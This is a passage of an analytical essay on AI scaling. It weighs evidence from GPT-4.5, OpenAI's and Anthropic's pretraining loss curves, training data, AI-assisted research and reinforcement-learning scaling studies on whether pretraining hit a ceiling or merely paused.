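GPT-4.5 was poorly received. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI at first described the model in its technical paper as not a frontier model, then deleted the line within hours. Altman praised the model's conversation and advice but warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for 57 to 63 per cent of queries, depending on the type, but in informal polls by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, most people preferred GPT-4o's writing.

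tmychow argues that GPT-4.5 was on trend nonetheless. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta had little time to improve its methods in between, differences among the models should mainly reflect computing power. tmychow fitted a line relating computing power to benchmark scores, extended it to ten times GPT-4's computing power, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on the line or above it. A second calculation, which started from GPT-4's scores and allowed for better methods, gave similar results.

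The argument has some weak points. It uses one company's models to predict another's, and the largest Llama model used less than a sixth of the computing power assumed for GPT-4.5. It also compares models after post-training, which, as one reader commented, has become more effective and perhaps more focused on particular tests, so it is hard to know how much of a score comes from the base model. The analysis is still evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped working, because a model from a failed run should not fall on the trend line.

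Critics could point instead to how OpenAI treated the model. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5 and changed its plans when the model was not a large improvement across the board. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, had already treated the absence of GPT-5 as the clearest evidence of that wall, since OpenAI had billions of dollars and every reason to build it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

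On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that on 14 July it would withdraw the model from its API, the service developers use to build AI models into their own software. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*) that the newer GPT-4.1 was as good or better in key areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to focus on building future models. Some developers were upset, and VentureBeat quotes several who used GPT-4.5 daily. Subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan kept access for longer. In an August post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman explained that the model "costs a lot of GPUs".

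OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June 2026, citing limited usage. The same notice set a date for retiring o3, a reasoning model, so age alone could explain the removal of GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. Age is a less convincing explanation for its earlier withdrawal from the API.

OpenAI's choices are good evidence that GPT-4.5 was not worth its running costs and that the company had hoped for more. They are not much evidence about whether its loss followed the scaling law. A run ten times larger could have reduced loss by the predicted 11 per cent, and OpenAI could still have preferred a smaller model that was better at coding. OpenAI may also have gained more from the run than the release showed. According to Interconnects, the company had probably been using Orion to train its smaller models, including the version of GPT-4o that people preferred in Karpathy's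 polls.

### Why GPT-5 used less computing power

GPT-5's smaller training run seemed to confirm that OpenAI had given up on scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI instead attributes the smaller run to the relative cost of pretraining and post-training.

Until 2024, companies typically used about a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made it possible to use much more in post-training, and Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. With its illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, compared with another $4 million for post-training. A company would therefore put its next dollar into post-training even if the pretraining scaling law held perfectly.

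Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match the performance that originally cost $202 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total computing budget for research and development was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of it went to experiments.

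OpenAI did not apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself because, according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Experiments on a larger model take longer and use more chips, and suitable training tasks take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore gave a smaller model as much post-training as it could.

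A hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 was probably out of reach. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run on this scale would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computing power. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, tripling computing power cuts the removable loss by only about 5 per cent. Pretraining could therefore have seemed to stall largely because companies were not scaling up the models they chose to sell.

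Some evidence counts against this favourable reading. Transformer describes Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blamed xAI's methods. They may be right, but then a bigger run was still not enough by itself. Epoch AI's account is also consistent with disappointment, because post-training would have looked less attractive if the large pretraining runs had produced the leap that OpenAI wanted.

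Post-training could not remain the cheaper way to improve models for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training computing power tenfold every four months. At that pace, the example's $2 million would become $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, when tripling it would cost as much as tripling the original pretraining budget. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to return to larger training runs, and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more computing power than GPT-4.5. With larger runs, pretraining loss should fall faster again if companies had only moved their spending to post-training, but it should fall much less than the scaling law predicts if they had run out of useful text.

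## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss measurements show about pretraining

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster again in early 2026, after hardly moving for almost three years. Pachocki published the figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Unlike the benchmark scores and anonymous accounts of 2024, these figures measure pretraining separately from everything a company does to a model afterwards. Both curves bear directly on whether pretraining slowed, but the flat stretch in OpenAI's could mean either that the method was reaching its limits or that OpenAI was making little use of it.

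### Thirteen models and one body of code

The chart that Pachocki published runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. According to Weights & Biases, a machine learning software company, OpenAI already preferred to measure loss on private code when it was developing GPT-4.5, because public tests tend to leak into training data and a model can then score well from memory. OpenAI's preference for this kind of test therefore predates the newest models on the chart.

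OpenAI's post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of 37 per cent, as a geometric average over the sample. The probability is 40 per cent at a loss of 0.91 and 47 per cent at 0.76. Much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict, so a small change in the average can reflect a much larger change on the difficult tokens.

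Surprisingly, as Mowshowitz points out, GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, has almost the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-4.5, which came between them, has a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so on this measure it was ahead of the models that OpenAI released during the rest of 2025. Loss falls steadily again starting with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is very large.

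GPT-4o and o3 both belong to the flat stretch. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their pretraining losses were roughly equal, although o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127. Much of that gain came from RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. Pretraining loss is therefore a poor measure of a finished product but a good way to study pretraining.

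### How sharp the change was

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and by about 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026. The second rate is 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide because the second line is based on less than a year of models.

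The older line overstates the improvement after GPT-4. It falls by 0.07 to 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026, depending on the starting point in 2022. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone is 0.08, so nearly all of the improvement that the line spreads over the whole period had happened by March 2023.

The horizontal axis shows when OpenAI released or evaluated a model, not when it pretrained the model. A company can build several products on one base model, or hold a base model back for months. If OpenAI trained few new large base models in 2024 and 2025, the chart would look flat even if the company's researchers were finding better ways to train them.

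Some of that progress may have gone into cheaper models. At launch, OpenAI charged a sixth as much for GPT-4o's input tokens as it had for GPT-4's. A lower price doesn't prove that a model costs less to run. But a company that can match an old loss with a much smaller model has improved its pretraining, and a chart of loss against time doesn't show that improvement.

How much extra computing power would it have taken to get from 0.91 to 0.76 without better methods? The answer depends on how much of the loss is irreducible, the E in the scaling law:

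C₂/C₁ = ((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/α)

With the exponent of 0.05 used above for Orion, the run would have to be about 37 times larger if E is zero and about 280 times larger if E is 0.30. Nobody outside OpenAI knows E or α for this sample of code, so these figures only give a sense of scale. They suggest that OpenAI needed more than a moderately larger run or a few small improvements.

### Whether the shape is real

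Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the shape of the chart might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenizer, the system that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use cl100k, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about twice as many possible tokens. With a larger vocabulary, each token usually covers more text, so the model makes fewer but harder predictions.

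Suppose the new system splits OpenAI's code into 5 per cent fewer tokens. A model that predicted the whole sample as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91/0.95 per token, or about 0.96. A model that scored 0.91 would have improved by about 0.05, but the chart would show no change. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It could not explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed the system again, and it could produce the fall in 2026 only if the new system split the code into more tokens.

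OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. But it tests every model on the same code, so an unusually easy sample lowers all the losses and has little effect on comparisons between models. A small sample might make a single model look better or worse than it is, but several successive models improved in 2026.

Ord's objection to the use of code is harder to dismiss. If OpenAI has been adding more code to its training data, newer models will predict code better even if they have improved less at everything else. In that case, the loss on ordinary prose should drop less in 2026, or not at all.

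In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov partly checks whether the emphasis on code matters. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which have 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. He adjusted for their different ways of splitting text and used only material written after all of them had finished training. Their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, and his estimate of how loss and release date together predict capability changed little whichever of the three he used. He concludes that the emphasis on code probably doesn't matter much.

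This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole change, but it doesn't rule it out. Large models predict all three kinds of text better than small ones, so losses on the three can correlate well across a wide range of model sizes even if one company's recent models have become unusually good at code. OpenAI could find out by running the same 13 models on a sample of new prose.

### What different causes would predict

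If the flat stretch and the later fall are both real, they have at least four possible causes, each with different implications for GPT-4.5, other companies and the next few years.

| Cause | GPT-4.5's loss | Loss at other companies | After the fast fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining was near its ceiling | Barely below GPT-4's | Flat once their runs were as large | Progress lasts only as long as a new form of pretraining does |
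| OpenAI's large runs failed or came late | Clearly below GPT-4's | Flat only where the same thing happened | Progress slows when stored-up improvements run out |
| Training data improved | No clear prediction | Falls whenever a company improves its data | Progress lasts while data can still get better |
| AI sped up research | No clear prediction | Falls faster from about the same time | Progress keeps speeding up |

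GPT-4.5 is the best evidence against a ceiling on pretraining. OpenAI trained it with perhaps ten times GPT-4's computing power, and its loss was low enough that the company's later models did not match it until 2026. Although the model disappointed many users, it had improved at the task OpenAI pretrained it on. Loss was therefore still falling with larger runs, which settles part of what the reports of 2024 left open. To tell whether it fell as much as the scaling law predicted, one would need to know how much computing power OpenAI used and what loss it forecast for the run.

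### Two years of improvements at once

The simplest explanation of OpenAI's chart is that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, kept inventing better methods in the meantime, and then used them all at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's fit.

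The rest of the timetable also fits. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the next large improvement. A very large training run takes three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up again with chips it had acquired while its runs were small. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

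The evidence is mostly circumstantial. Brockman had an interest in making a new model sound momentous, and gw relies on what people in the industry commonly believe about the failed runs. But the size of the change is about right. At the fourfold yearly gain in efficiency that tmychow assumed, two years of better methods would be worth a 16-fold increase in computing power. If none of the loss is irreducible, a run somewhat more than twice as large would then be enough to reach the 37-fold total calculated above. If the irreducible loss, E, is 0.30, the run would have to be almost 18 times as large, which is much harder to believe as a single step than as several.

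A company can also accumulate better methods without noticing how valuable they are, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A company that discovers several such designs while its large runs are failing would see only modest gains in its small experiments, then get the full benefit in its next successful large run.

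If 2026 was a year of catching up, loss should go back to falling at something like its average rate. METR's two lines together fall by about 0.20 in a little over four years, an average of just under 0.05 a year. A year after reaching 0.76, OpenAI's loss would be about 0.71 at that rate, or about 0.60 if the new pace continues. That difference is large enough to show up even in a small test set, if OpenAI keeps publishing its figures. Pachocki himself thinks another burst of pretraining advances is possible as soon as 2027.

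### Data and AI-assisted research

An improvement in training data could look like an improvement in method, and pretraining was supposed to be short of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model, which included that year's publicly known technical improvements. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations.

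Loss could not be used to compare the models, because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. The comparison used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest scale, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as 12 times as much computing power, and six years of improvements in models had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

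Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from collecting more of the internet, extracting the text better and choosing what to keep, which weakens Sutskever's comparison of data to fossil fuel. A fixed stock of raw text can therefore yield better training data for years. Raschka similarly counts changes to the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous improvements that he says companies will keep finding.

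However, the study is a weak guide to OpenAI's 2026 models. GPT-4's training took about two million times as many operations as the largest models in the experiment. If some improvements in model design only help in large runs, as Davidson argues, the 3.7-fold figure is too low for a leading company. The public recipes may also lag behind private ones. If progress were 1.9-fold a year, two years of it would equal less than a fourfold increase in computing power, so OpenAI would have needed a run ten times larger even under the most favourable assumption about E.

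Better data also doesn't explain why the change was so abrupt. Patel and Han's collections come from successive years, and a company that adopted such improvements as they appeared would have seen its loss decline gradually. For better data to produce a bend in February 2026, OpenAI must have found something unusual at about that time or saved its improvements for one large run. The second possibility is a version of gw's explanation, with better data among the things that had accumulated.

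AI systems may also have helped to design their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this effect, though it concerns a different company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the company's speed-up over the past year. He argues that AI caused less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

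He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples the computing power for experiments, progress is four times as fast. To make progress seven times as fast without more computing power, AI would have to make researchers about 34 times as productive.

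That makes AI assistance unlikely to be the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold change. The timing also counts against it. With a training run of three or four months, plus preparation and post-training, much of the research behind a model released in early 2026 must date from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems were less useful to researchers. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for the models at the end of 2026. It could also keep loss falling quickly after OpenAI has used up its older improvements, and it would then be hard to tell the two explanations apart from the chart alone.

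### Anthropic's curve and Gemini 3

Kaplan's chart, published on 4 December 2026, shows loss falling over time at Anthropic too. According to Techkoll's account of METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss continued to fall before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. It then seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The decline before 2026 suggests that pretraining had not reached a general limit in 2023, since such a limit should have affected Anthropic as well.

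The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The shapes suggest that the flat stretch was largely specific to OpenAI. Training text was scarce for both companies, and both knew the same published methods, so a difference in how their large runs turned out, or in how large they chose to make them, explains the contrast better than a limit on pretraining does.

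Anthropic's speed-up is more of a problem for gw's argument, because a company without a long pause should have had fewer unused improvements to release. AI-assisted research or a larger supply of chips could explain why both companies sped up. Broad capability scores show no matching break at either point, which METR's researchers think may be because models also differ in how well they use long answers. The coincidence is weak evidence, since it involves only two companies and a less distinct change.

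Google has not published a comparable curve, but it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, while OpenAI's loss was still flat. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training and said that the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. He was speaking at a product launch and gave no figures, so his claim deserves about as much trust as Altman's "there is no wall", but it agrees with Anthropic's record. A year earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said that a Gemini model fell short of expectations, so Google's difficulties in 2024 did not prevent a large gain from pretraining soon afterwards.

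### A pause rather than a ceiling

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models barely improved in loss between March 2023 and the end of 2025, a pause long enough to matter for the products people used. But pretraining did not level off as an S-curve would. GPT-4.5, a larger run, still reached a lower loss in the middle of the pause, Anthropic's loss kept falling, and OpenAI's began to fall quickly as soon as it had a new generation of base models.

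It is harder to say whether 2026 began a new curve. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help a great deal. If the 2026 models lie on an extension of the line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI mainly caught up on size. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found a more efficient way to pretrain. A new curve in the full sense would also require that the older recipe flattened at large scale while the newer one kept improving.

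Davidson describes an experiment that companies could use for the second question. They would train a small version of the new model with the previous year's computing power, then work out how much computing power the old methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient in a comparison of the full-sized models but only 2.5 times as efficient at the older scale. Such results would show how much of OpenAI's fall came from the methods themselves and how much from using them in larger runs.

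The first premise of the S-curve argument is therefore true only in a weak form. Pretraining did slow at the leading company, but probably because runs failed and the company had a better use for the money, not because the method had reached its limit. Reasoning training arrived during this interruption, so the episode is a poor example of one method taking over as another reaches its limit.

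## Reinforcement learning and test-time compute as a second source of gains

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their pretraining loss barely changed. Most of the improvement probably came from what the company did after pretraining. According to the S-curve argument, it came from reasoning training, and the argument's second premise is that reasoning training follows its own S-curve, with a separate ceiling. It is much easier to show that reasoning training was a second source of gains than that it has a separate ceiling.

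### Training a reasoning model

Leading companies say little about how they train reasoning models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published a full recipe, which they developed mainly at Meta on a model with 8 billion parameters. After pretraining, they first train the model on written-out solutions, so that it produces a block of reasoning followed by an answer. RL then repeats a short cycle:

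1. Draw 48 mathematics problems from a collection of about 53,000, and have the model attempt each one 16 times, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt.
2. Have a program compare each final answer with the known one. A correct attempt earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Nobody grades the reasoning.
3. Subtract the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct attempt scores +1.5 and each incorrect one −0.5.
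4. Adjust the model so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score. Then start again with the updated model.

If only one attempt in 16 is correct, it scores +1.875 and the others −0.125, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues drop such problems from the batch, and permanently remove any problem that the model already solves at least 90 per cent of the time. A collection of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

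Longer reasoning helps because it leaves room to catch mistakes, although nothing in this training cycle rewards length itself. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. It will then reach the correct answer in 36 per cent of its attempts. If it checks its steps and repairs half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 60 per cent, and if it repairs four-fifths of them, to 82 per cent. Attempts that include checking are longer and make up a disproportionate share of the successes, so training makes checking more common. Attempts can grow so long that they destabilise training. Khatri and colleagues cut them off after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens by inserting an instruction to stop thinking and answer.

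Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of test-time compute by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from Sonnet 3.6. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its advantage came from those extra tokens. Ord made the same case earlier in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

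### The two curves published with o1

OpenAI showed both effects when it announced o1 in September 2024. Two charts plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against RL compute and test-time compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold range. Ord estimates from the charts that accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent as RL compute increased, and from about 20 to 80 per cent as test-time compute increased. The points lay close to straight lines, so each tenfold increase in compute added about 17 percentage points for RL and about 30 at test time.

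When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it reported that large-scale RL followed the same trend as GPT pretraining: more compute brought better performance. It had increased both training compute and test-time reasoning by another factor of ten. On a chart from that launch, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increases 10,000-fold across the two models.

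These charts can't show where RL levels off. Ord takes the straight lines to be the middle of a larger S-curve, and a percentage score has to flatten eventually anyway. The charts also don't cleanly separate the effects of RL training and test-time compute. If o1's attempts grew longer as RL went on, part of the gain in the first chart came from test-time compute.

### Same pretraining loss, much higher score

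The clearest evidence that something besides pretraining matters comes from GPT-4o and o3, the two models Lorica singled out, whose pretraining losses are about the same. They score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's own table lists o3 at 147, with a 90 per cent interval from 145 to 148.5, which still leaves a gap of about 20 points. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improve by about 6 points a year. At that rate the gap would take more than three years to close, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

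The 20 points include the effects of everything OpenAI did after pretraining: RL, ordinary post-training, and letting the model write longer answers. The comparison shows that a second input exists, but because it holds the quality of the base model fixed, it can't show what the same RL would have done for a weaker or stronger one.

Ivanov finds a similar effect outside OpenAI. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a given base-model loss rise over time 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models' scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something pretraining loss doesn't capture. Some of that half may come from training on stronger models' outputs rather than from RL, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

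### A ceiling and a speed for RL

To find out how RL itself scales, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, an hour of work by one chip being one GPU-hour. They held back 1,000 of their problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps, and fitted an S-curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct, C is the computing power spent on RL, and R₀ is the share correct at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. R follows the logistic curve described earlier when plotted against the logarithm of C.

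Their largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. From the first half alone, they estimated a ceiling of 0.645 and a steepness of 1.70, and the resulting curve closely predicted the second half. If we assume, for illustration, a starting share of 25 per cent and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, the model would get 26 per cent right after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45 per cent after 10,000, 55 per cent after 20,000, 62 per cent after 50,000 and 64 per cent after 100,000. Doubling the run from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds 10 points, while doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 adds less than 2.

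If a better recipe halved the midpoint, the model would get 55 per cent right instead of 45 after 10,000 GPU-hours, but 64.3 per cent instead of 63.7 after 100,000. Speed therefore matters a great deal in a small experiment but very little in a long training run, where the result depends on the ceiling. A recipe that does better than another at small scale can do worse at large scale, as several did in these experiments.

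| Choice | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Rule for turning rewards into updates | Ceiling, by a large margin in the basic recipe |
| More exact arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic recipe |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Ceiling, with slower progress at first |
| More problems per batch | Ceiling, with slower progress at first |
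| Larger base model | Ceiling, and it needs less RL to reach a given score |
| Generating attempts and training at the same time | Speed |
| How to average and rescale the scores | Mostly speed |
| Penalising long attempts | Mostly speed |

The technical choices mattered less once the recipe was good. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best options and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling mostly stayed within their 0.02 margin of error, and only the speed changed. The base model mattered more. Llama 4 Scout, a bigger model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

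The ceiling of 0.645 applies only to one base model trained repeatedly on one collection of problems, and to a score that could never exceed 1. A company that adds harder problems or starts from a better model would get a different curve. The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve researchers choose to fit. A power law fitted to the same first half of the run puts the ceiling at 1.0, or at 0.74 if the fit leaves out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve gives 0.645 in both cases and predicted the rest of the run, which is a good reason to prefer it here. But Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, notes that researchers have not agreed on a formula for post-training or test-time compute.

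### Varying pretraining and RL together

Khatri and colleagues varied RL and mostly held pretraining fixed. Testing whether RL is a separate curve requires varying both, which is far too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both using chess.

Their models have 5 million to 1 billion parameters and pretrain on up to 54 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, learning to predict the next move. The reasoning consists entirely of chess moves. Before it commits to a move, a model writes out several ways the game might continue, in a format it learned from examples. In the RL stage it solves puzzles, and earns a reward of 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 pretrained models of four sizes and summarised the results in a joint law:

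R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles a model solves on a single attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on, and C is the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at that amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

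g grows with the amount of pretraining, and only slightly with model size, whereas it would be constant if the effects of pretraining and RL simply added up. In the fits, pretraining on ten times as many tokens raises the gain from each later tenfold increase in RL by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Lower pretraining loss also predicts a higher score at any given amount of RL. More RL did not erase these differences, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL continued.

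The law also gives the best split of a computing budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little with a weak model. As the budget grows, pretraining brings smaller gains and the best share for RL rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Across model sizes, the fitted law puts it at about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one of 680 million. Splits close to the best one do almost as well. Pretraining compute also keeps growing, though more slowly than RL compute. If a budget grew tenfold while the best RL share rose from 20 to 28 per cent, RL compute would rise 14-fold and pretraining compute ninefold.

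Shen and colleagues could not measure the ceiling of RL for most of their models because the runs ended long before the curves flattened. As with other S-curves, the early data fitted many ceilings about equally well. They therefore replaced the S-curve in the joint law with the straight line, although the line is accurate only in the middle of the curve. They would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run to find the ceilings of the larger models.

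Only the 20-million-parameter models got close enough to saturation to allow an estimate of their RL ceilings. The estimates varied almost fourfold, from 0.12 to 0.47, and were generally higher for models with lower pretraining loss. This is the most direct evidence on the second premise, because these ten models differed only in how much they had pretrained.

These results warrant caution because the models are tiny, the law fails on easy puzzles that strong models have nearly mastered, and its typical error rose to about 5 percentage points when Shen and colleagues used it to predict results for their largest model size from the smaller ones. However, they found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

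### Whether RL adds ability

If RL could only draw out what a base model already knew, pretraining would entirely determine the limit of what RL could achieve. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this in 2025, based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Reasoning models do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but Yue and colleagues found that the base models catch up with or even overtake them when k is large.

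Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second. RL might raise the first success rate to 90 per cent but reduce the second to zero by making the model's answers less varied. The reasoning model then does better on average with one attempt per problem, but the base model is likely to solve more problems with 256.

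Other researchers disagreed. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which showed that RL can combine pretrained skills into new ones. They also cite a study by Sun and colleagues, who saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, in which a small model trained with RL for 16,000 GPU-hours learned solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

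Chess lets researchers examine the disagreement in detail, because they can list every legal move and the probability the model gives it. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These effects partly cancel out over many attempts. For the larger models, RL barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts and sometimes slightly reduced it, while more pretraining raised it.

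RL can make a solution much easier to find by raising the probability of each move, because these probabilities multiply. If a puzzle needs three correct moves and the model gives each a probability of 4 per cent, it will find the solution about once in 16,000 attempts. If RL raises each probability to 60 per cent, the model succeeds more than a fifth of the time. A defender of Yue and colleagues could still say that the old model was already able to make the moves, since a probability below 5 per cent is not zero. Whether RL has added a new ability depends on how many attempts one would allow the old model, and for a task that takes hundreds of steps no practical number is enough. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accordingly counts many of METR's longer tasks among those that RL made possible and that no amount of test-time compute would have made possible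 before.

Yue and colleagues are probably right that RL builds on behaviour the base model already produces occasionally, since RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model samples. That doesn't mean the gains are small or superficial.

### Whether RL is an expensive way to improve

Ord accepts that reasoning training worked but argues that companies can't repeat the gains at a reasonable price. In the charts for o1, the line for RL compute has about half the slope of the line for test-time compute. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, an improvement that takes 100 times as much test-time compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Later models fit the pattern. Ord calculates that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much RL compute.

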